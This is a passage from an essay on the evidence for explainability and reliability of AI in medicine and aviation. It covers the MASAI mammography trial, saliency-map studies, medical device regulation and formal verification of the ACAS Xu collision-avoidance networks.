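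The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a network needs retesting more often. An aspirin tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, but a network's accuracy can depend on the scanner, the local patients and how staff keep records. The manufacturer can also change the network after the trial.

### The Swedish breast screening trial

Much of the evidence for medical AI comes from outside patient care. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI's system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for physicians. A system's accuracy on such cases may not carry over to doctors who use it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) describes a randomised trial, also on written cases, in which GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with access to it scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% scored by physicians without it.

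The Swedish trial, called MASAI, tested AI in a working screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the trial's main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The table combines this result with an earlier analysis of the same women.

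| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

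Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The difference in cancers found is unlikely to be due to chance.

The result for interval cancers is less certain. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and Science Media Centre Spain (2026) credits AI with the reduction. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they narrowly did. The trial shows that halving the reading for most scans did not make interval cancers much more common.

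Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and treating those would hurt women without helping them. Detecting either kind of cancer raises sensitivity. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured breast cancer deaths or this kind of overdiagnosis. The AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 compared with 89, which is encouraging.

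Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, points out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and the researchers had no data on ethnicity. The trial also can't show how years of AI use affect doctors' own skills. In a smaller colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviews, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards, though other changes over time could explain the drop.

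Even so, this is far better evidence than anyone has for a hiring score or a reoffending score. Explanations also matter less in screening because later tests can correct some of its errors. If a radiologist calls a woman back, further scans and perhaps a biopsy show whether she has cancer, but no later test shows whether a refused borrower would have repaid.

### Why asthma seemed to lower the risk of death

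A medical model can go wrong before it reaches a trial, as a study of pneumonia shows. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. But a simpler system, which learned readable rules from the same kind of records, produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

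The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients overall. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk would have withheld the treatment that lowered it.

The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, for example by removing that input. They rejected it because they didn't know what similar patterns it had learned. If pregnant women had also received extra care, the network might have underestimated their risk too. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see and change its weight on asthma.

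Caruana and colleagues later used records of 14,199 of these patients to build a more flexible readable model, training it on 9,847 and testing it on the other 4,352:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one input, such as age, affects the risk, and each fᵢⱼ shows the extra effect of a pair of inputs. A doctor can look at every curve and redraw any that seem dangerous. The model rated a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression. The old network had beaten logistic regression by about two percentage points on these data, so the readable model was roughly as accurate as the network.

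It also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care.

London replies that the asthma prediction was correct about who dies under normal care, which was the question the data could answer. The mistake was using it to decide who can safely stay at home. On this view, developers should validate a model for the exact decision it will support, and a readable model may even lead doctors to mistake its associations for causes.

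I think London is right about the mistake but underestimates how hard it is to find by testing. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed it, because those asthma patients also got intensive care. A trial that let the model send patients home could have revealed it, but only by putting asthma patients in danger. Reading the model first took almost no effort, but it required doctors who knew that asthma is dangerous. A pattern that medicine doesn't yet understand would be harder to judge.

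### Models that fail at a new hospital

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis warning model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems. The model used regression, not deep learning, but hundreds of hospitals used it and Epic kept its details secret. Epic had reported that the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. In 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, the figure was 63%, where 50% is chance. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

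Neural networks can fail in the same way. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained one to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. On new images from those systems, it ranked an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it 93% of the time. On images from a third system, it did so only 82% of the time. Pneumonia was much more common in one of the original systems' images than in the other's, and networks could identify which system an image came from almost perfectly. Ranking every image from the system with more pneumonia above every image from the other would have been right 86% of the time.

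These failures are evidence against relying on the developer's own tests, but not against testing in general. Wong and colleagues found the problem by measuring performance at their own hospital, which any hospital with enough records could do before using a model. An explanation might have helped find the cause, especially for the X-ray network.

### What saliency maps show

A saliency map is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image said to have driven a network's output. In its simplest form, it gives each pixel the value

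sᵢ = |∂f / ∂xᵢ|

where f is the network's score for a diagnosis and xᵢ is the pixel's brightness. The value shows how much the score would move if that pixel changed slightly. Pixels with high values appear bright, so the doctor sees a glowing patch on the X-ray.

An input can affect a decision even when its slope is zero. In the toy hiring network, small changes to either input made no difference for the applicant with four years out of work, so both inputs would have a saliency of zero, although a much shorter break would have got the applicant an interview. Other methods are designed to avoid such problems. Grad-CAM, the most common of these in medical imaging, uses slopes at a late layer of the network, where units respond to larger patterns.

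Researchers can test whether a map reflects the network by replacing the trained weights with random numbers. The network then no longer recognises anything, so a faithful map should change completely. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical ultrasound* explains that a map that still looks similar is hard to attribute to anything the network learned. When Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in 2018, simple slopes and Grad-CAM passed, but some popular methods, which were mostly tracing edges in the image, produced nearly the same picture as before.

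In 2021 Nishanth Arun and colleagues ran four tests on eight saliency-map methods, using chest X-rays. They checked whether the maps found the abnormality, changed when the network's weights were randomized, stayed similar when the network was retrained, and stayed similar for a different network design. Every method failed at least one test. According to *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* (2026), slight noise in a heart recording can also drastically shift the highlighted area without changing the prediction.

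*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) adds that maps often highlight surgical staples, pen marks and scanner artefacts, and treats this as a weakness of the maps. But if the network relied on a pen mark, a map that highlights it is correct, and the developer should fix the network. A map shows where the network was sensitive but not what it detected, so the greater danger is a map that highlights the right part of the lung when the network has responded to something else there, such as a chest tube.

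### Whether explanations help clinicians

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Researchers can test this by giving some clinicians the AI's prediction with an explanation and others only the prediction.

In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Some cases came with predictions from a deliberately biased model, which might diagnose pneumonia because the patient was over 80. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that these predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. With explanations added, accuracy was still 9.1 points below normal, and the improvement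 could be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, but this did not help clinicians recover their accuracy.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the study to argue that developers should verify systems instead of explaining them. The study shows that explanations were a poor safeguard against a bad model. Accuracy fell slightly more without explanations, however, so the study doesn't show that they did harm.

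The newer evidence is mixed and often weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged or used explanations, and rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Of the 34 studies that measured effects on decisions, 23 reported a benefit, but some of the gains counted as benefits of explanations came from the AI's predictions. In one of the 23 studies, 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when a saliency map was added, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

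Only six of the 51 studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from the AI's mistakes. Explanations helped in two, did harm in two, had no effect in one and had mixed results in one. In one of the negative studies, clinicians followed 86% of the predictions that the researchers knew were wrong. The two successful studies used unusual designs that discouraged quick agreement, such as giving arguments for competing diagnoses. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), which compared several explanation formats, physicians trusted half of the false AI diagnoses, and heatmaps led to the most wrong answers.

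An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 days with a network's estimate and 14.3 days when the network also showed similar images from its training data. The improvement from adding those images was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with the explanations than without. The clinicians' average confidence still rose slightly. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit.

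Written explanations from language models look more promising at first. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

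When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists followed 30.4% of the step-by-step answers and 30.6% of the plain ones, which doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors. The third format, a list of five possible diagnoses, did worst, since radiologists followed its top suggestion 80% of the time in such cases. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its steps, 80% of the time compared with 75%, so some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may come from better answers. When the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect.

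In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability on the grounds that clinicians may prefer systems they can understand, and an accurate system does no good if nobody uses it. They therefore suggest that preferring accurate black boxes may itself be a lethal prejudice, reversing London's charge. One of the better studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review partly supports them, because 45 emergency physicians did not change their diagnoses in response to an accurate model. But those physicians had saliency maps, so adding an explanation to a black box did not solve the problem.

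### What device regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general rule that a medical AI device must be explainable. A manufacturer must show that the device is safe and effective or, for most AI devices, that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Good performance can be enough for the FDA to authorise an opaque system. After a study of 900 people, for example, it authorised a deep learning system that detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist. Sánchez reports that the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in that study. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe the model, its data, its limits and its performance in different groups of patients.

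American law uses explainability to decide which software the FDA regulates. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

These rules require much less than London does. John Lin and colleagues (2025) found that only six of the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices cleared by 2023 reported a randomised trial. A hospital that buys an authorised device therefore can't assume that anyone has tested it as thoroughly as the Swedish researchers tested Transpara.

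The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to design software for "repeatability, reliability and performance" in its intended use and to support it with clinical evidence. For most diagnostic software, an independent body checks compliance before sale. The AI Act adds duties to help users interpret such devices' output and to allow human oversight. Under the Act as adopted, both duties start in August 2027 for medical devices, but the Commission has proposed postponing them. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions doesn't cover systems that count as high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a woman can't use it to find out why her mammogram got a low score.

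Both systems let manufacturers plan updates in advance. In the US, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, the tests for each one and the risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still need one. In Europe, the independent body generally has to review significant changes, but changes that the provider specified and had assessed at the start don't need a new assessment under the AI Act.

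Transpara shows why updates are difficult for anyone who relies on trials. MASAI tested version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) compared that version with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, against 87.1% for the older one. In a programme like the Swedish one, two radiologists would therefore have read the images of more of those women. The update looks like an improvement, but a test on old images can't measure how radiologists would respond to the new scores. A second trial could, but MASAI took almost five years from its first participant to its results on interval cancers.

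## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving how a neural network behaves

Engineers can prove that some small neural networks never give a particular wrong answer for any input within stated limits. This is a stronger guarantee than a clinical trial provides, and they can repeat the proof for a new version in hours or days. The best-known example is a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions.

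### A table of advice, compressed into networks

Large airliners must carry a system called TCAS, which warns pilots about nearby aircraft. ACAS X is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu either indicates that the aircraft is clear of conflict or directs it to turn left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second (weak) or 3 degrees per second (strong).

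Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, explain where this advice comes from. Designers start with a model of how aircraft move and put a cost on each bad outcome, such as a collision or an unnecessary alert. A computer then works out the expected cost of each piece of advice in each situation:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

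Here s is the situation, a is the advice, and c is the immediate cost. P is the probability that the advice leads to situation s′ at the next step, and the last term is the cost of the best advice from there on. As an invented example, suppose a collision costs 10,000 and a turn costs 1. If flying straight on carries a 1% risk of collision, its expected cost is 100. A turn that cuts the risk to 0.1% has an expected cost of 11, so the system advises the turn.

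The computer stores the results in a table. Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until they are at similar heights, and the previous advice. The table holds five costs for each of 120 million combinations. It takes up more than 2 gigabytes, but the computers already certified for aircraft can hold only perhaps 120 megabytes.

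Julian and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. They split the table into 45 parts, according to the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach similar heights, and trained one network on each part. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers of 45 units, with about 11,000 parameters. Together, the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

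The best and second-best advice often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can swap them. This made an ordinary error measure inadequate for training. In an earlier test with one large network, ordinary training preserved only 72–74% of the table's advice to turn. Penalising errors more heavily when they made the best advice look worse, or other advice look better, raised the share to 90–94%.

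In 10 million simulated encounters, there were about 1,470 near-collisions with the table and about 1,450 with the final set of networks, which is practically the same. There were about 1,850 with an earlier set of 45 networks, although plots of its advice looked much like the table's.

This case is unusually favourable for deep learning because designers have already used the motion of aircraft to work out how to avoid a collision, and the networks only have to copy the resulting table of answers. Engineers can compare a network with the table at every listed situation, whereas a lender has no list of correct decisions to compare its model with. The inputs are also few and physical, so engineers can write a safety requirement as limits on distances, angles and speeds. Finally, the networks are tiny, and their parameters don't change in flight.

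Comparing the network with the table still leaves gaps, because real aircraft are almost never at exactly the listed distances and angles. A network could match the table at two neighbouring points and do something dangerous between them, and simulations can miss this too.

### How to prove something about a network

Formal verification closes these gaps with a mathematical proof. Engineers first state a property that the output f(x) must satisfy for every input x in a range X. A program then searches the range for an input that violates the property. If the program shows that there is none, it has proved the property for infinitely many inputs.

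Take a toy network with two inputs, x and y, which are the heights of two aircraft above a certain level in thousands of feet:

h₁ = max(0, x − y)

h₂ = max(0, y − x)

score = h₁ + h₂

The system reports "clear" only if the score is at least 1.5. Its designers want to prove that it never reports "clear" when both aircraft are in the same 1,000-foot layer, which means x and y are each between 0 and 1.

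The simplest method is to work out the lowest and highest value that each unit can take. The difference x − y lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, as does h₂. Adding these limits puts the score between 0 and 2. Since 2 is more than 1.5, this method can't rule out a false "clear".

Yet the network is safe, because h₁ and h₂ cannot both equal 1. The first requires x = 1 and y = 0, while the second requires x = 0 and y = 1. Interval bounds are too loose here because they treat the two units as independent, although both depend on the same heights. In a network with many layers, the bounds can get looser with each layer until they are useless.

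Splitting the problem into cases solves this. If x is at least y, then h₂ is zero and the score is x − y, which is at most 1. If y is larger, then h₁ is zero and the score is also at most 1. The score therefore never reaches 1.5, which proves the property. Halving each input's range and computing bounds for the four smaller boxes would also work, since the score's upper bound in each box is 1.

Each hidden unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. For any one combination, the network is a weighted sum, which standard software handles easily, but there are too many combinations to check one by one.

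### What the 2017 study proved

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to avoid most of these cases. Their program writes the network as a set of linear equations, plus the ReLU rule, max(0, input), for each hidden unit. It looks for values that satisfy the equations but violate the safety property, temporarily letting some units break the ReLU rule. It then repairs these units one at a time, and splits a unit into on and off cases only when it has needed five repairs. The program also keeps tightening the bounds on every unit. After it had split about 10% of the units, the bounds often determined whether the rest were on or off.

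They tested ten properties on a set of 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 hidden units each. These are some of the results:

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the cost of "clear" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never says "clear" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved | 11 hours |
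| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the height difference is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |
| If the height difference is large, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time | – |

The method is useful even when a proof fails. For the false property, the program produced a specific situation where the network disagreed with the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network to fix this.

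For speed, the program that produced the proofs used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Such rounding is also why language models' answers vary with server traffic. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated rounding error, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a correct result.

A proof like this also gives outsiders reliable information. The rule "never clear when another aircraft is directly ahead" has no exceptions. It is similar to anchors that hold in 100% of cases, which Günther and colleagues found informative no matter how complex the model is.

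### Larger networks since 2017

Verification has become much faster. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification programs, uses the ACAS Xu networks as a standard test and allows about two minutes per question. By 2022 the best programs answered nearly all the ACAS Xu questions in that time. The competition has also included VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier with 138 million learned numbers. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the Reluplex method to convolutional networks.

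These larger figures make the progress look greater than it is. A check on ACAS Xu can cover every encounter in which another aircraft is directly ahead, while a check on an image classifier usually covers only tiny changes to the pixels of one photograph. Larger ranges of inputs are harder to check because more of the network's units could be either on or off. When Katz and colleagues tested changes around one ACAS Xu situation, a proof took 6 seconds for small changes and four hours for changes ten times as large.

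Katz and colleagues showed that checking properties of such networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow exponentially in the worst case. Good programs avoid the worst case surprisingly often, but today's large language models have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters as VGG-16, and nobody can prove comparably broad properties of them.

### Whether the networks, the table or the properties are right

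*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, April 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables again. The networks matched the table in 92–99% of the situations where its answer is "clear", but in only 57–70% of those where its answer is a turn. An average over all situations would largely hide this difference, because "clear" is by far the most common answer.

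Their tables list nearly 450 million situations, compared with 120 million in the 2018 study, so some of the disagreement may come from using different versions of the table. Some mismatches, such as a weak turn instead of a strong one, may also be harmless, but a simulated average can't establish whether all of them are.

They also checked the ten safety properties against the tables and found that four of them fail in at least two of the five tables. Katz and colleagues had tested some of these on only one network, so the results don't always conflict. Still, a network could satisfy a safety property that the certified table violates. Someone would then have to judge whether to correct the table or the property, because this can't be settled by proof. Katz and colleagues faced a similar choice when 35 networks violated one property, and they concluded that the networks' behaviour was acceptable.

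Boniol and colleagues doubt that the system needs neural networks. They compress each table into a binary decision diagram, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that merges identical branches. The five diagrams take up about 12 megabytes in total, reproduce the tables' advice exactly, and run faster on average than the networks. Nobody could read one of these diagrams, which become about 1.5 million lines of code, but a program can check any property on them without approximation. Their one serious drawback is that they store only the best advice, not the costs that ACAS Xu needs to combine advice about several aircraft.

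Rudin's weaker proposal is that anyone who introduces a black box should report how well interpretable methods perform. Those methods could reasonably include exact ones like this. Judging by this comparison, a network may be unnecessary for encounters with a single aircraft.

### What Europe's aviation regulator proposes

Engineers certify ordinary aircraft software by tracing each requirement to the code that implements it. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that this doesn't work for a neural network because its behaviour comes mainly from data rather than written instructions. A reviewer can't point to the weights that implement "never clear when another aircraft is ahead".

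The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing rules to fill this gap. It published guidance for machine learning in March 2024 and its first proposed regulation, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The EU's AI Act leaves most aviation matters to aviation law, and EASA wrote the proposal to bring the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into that law. Comments closed in March 2026. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, as of 10 September EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published a second proposal, which would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

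In a paper for a conference that month, EASA (2026) summarised what it wants from developers:

- **A declared operational domain.** The developer states the conditions in which the system should work, and shows that it is safe and reliable within them.
- **Learning assurance.** The developer justifies how it chose, labelled and checked the training data, and tests whether the network copes with new and disturbed inputs.
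- **Explainability.** Users and authorities get the information they need to understand the system's purpose, limits and outputs, in as much detail as the situation calls for.
- **Monitoring and human oversight.** The operator watches for worsening performance, and the people involved have a realistic role.

This standard of explainability differs from the one the CJEU set for CK's credit check. Pilots need to know when they can rely on advice, and a full account of the calculation wouldn't help them in the seconds before a collision. A formal proof could supply some of the evidence for learning assurance, and the declared domain defines the range of inputs for engineers to cover. But defining that domain is difficult, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers have no further guidance on how to do it.

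EASA also sorts systems by how much people are involved. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems can run with little or no human intervention. The November 2025 proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance on Level 3 and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and took comments until 12 August. An unmanned aircraft that turns by itself could fall under Level 2 or Level 3, depending on how closely a remote pilot supervises it.

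A separate industry standard would require frozen models, which stop learning before they enter service. The August 2025 draft by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) covers only networks that learn from labelled examples, and only up to assurance level C. The stricter levels, A and B, are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Collision avoidance is probably one of these functions. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* explores how developers could make a safety case for a network at level A.

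Freezing a model keeps its tests and proofs valid in service, but any retraining, even to fix a fault, means repeating them.

### What a proof leaves out

A proof about ACAS Xu's networks can establish what they advise, but not that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Even if a network always advises a turn when another aircraft is ahead, the turn might come too late, the sensors might give the wrong distance, or the other aircraft might turn the same way. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work on whether a controller's advice prevents collisions.

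For many other tasks, nobody can write down the property to prove. Delseny and colleagues, who include engineers from Airbus and Thales, count this among the main challenges in certifying machine learning. In collision avoidance, "directly ahead" can be defined as a range of angles, but no list of pixel limits identifies the mammograms that show cancer, so radiologists can't use such a list in place of a network.

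Engineers can still prove that small changes don't affect a decision:

if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ δ for every input i, then x and x′ get the same answer

Such a proof rules out some arbitrary behaviour, but it doesn't show that the network's answer is right. If a network misses a tumour, the proof would only guarantee that it also misses the tumour in slightly different versions of the image.

Lending falls in between. "More debt never lowers the estimated risk" is a precise property, and the constrained network in the banking example satisfies it by design, without any search for counterexamples. But Ana's lender can't express "never refuse someone who would have repaid" as limits on the network's inputs, because nothing in her application establishes whether she would repay.

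### An argument that digital computers can't be transparent

Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024) argue in *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints* that some limits come from digital computers themselves. They call a computation transparent if its method is guaranteed to give the right answer to any required accuracy, or at least to make clear when it can't. They ask whether deep learning can meet this standard for inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from incomplete measurements.

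In a small example of the difficulty, a scanner measures a combination of two brightness values, x and y, giving x + (1 + ε)y = 1, where ε is very close to zero. Many pairs fit, so the software picks the one with the smallest total brightness. That pair is x = 0 and y close to 1 if ε is slightly above zero, but x = 1 and y = 0 if ε is slightly below zero.

A digital computer reads ε one digit at a time. If every digit so far is zero, it can't determine whether a later one will differ, however many it reads. Any answer it gives after finitely many digits will be badly wrong for some value of ε that begins with the same digits. An idealised analog machine that handles exact numbers could check the sign of ε in one step. Boche and colleagues conclude that such machines could solve inverse problems transparently under fairly general conditions, while digital ones can't guarantee this to the same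 degree.

The result rules out any single method that works for every problem in a broad class, but Boche and colleagues point out that reliable methods could still exist for narrower problems. In the example, a guarantee that ε is at least 0.001 away from zero would be enough. The result also doesn't show that running on a digital chip makes a trained network opaque. ACAS Xu's networks have a finite list of weights, and a digital computer can calculate their outputs to whatever accuracy is needed.

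The analog machine is also a mathematical idealisation. Real analog devices are noisy and don't store exact numbers, and Boche and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether anyone can build one that delivers the theoretical benefit. Their definition also requires only that the calculation be correct, not that people can understand the reasons for the result, so Ana could get an accurate result from such a machine and still not know why it refused her.
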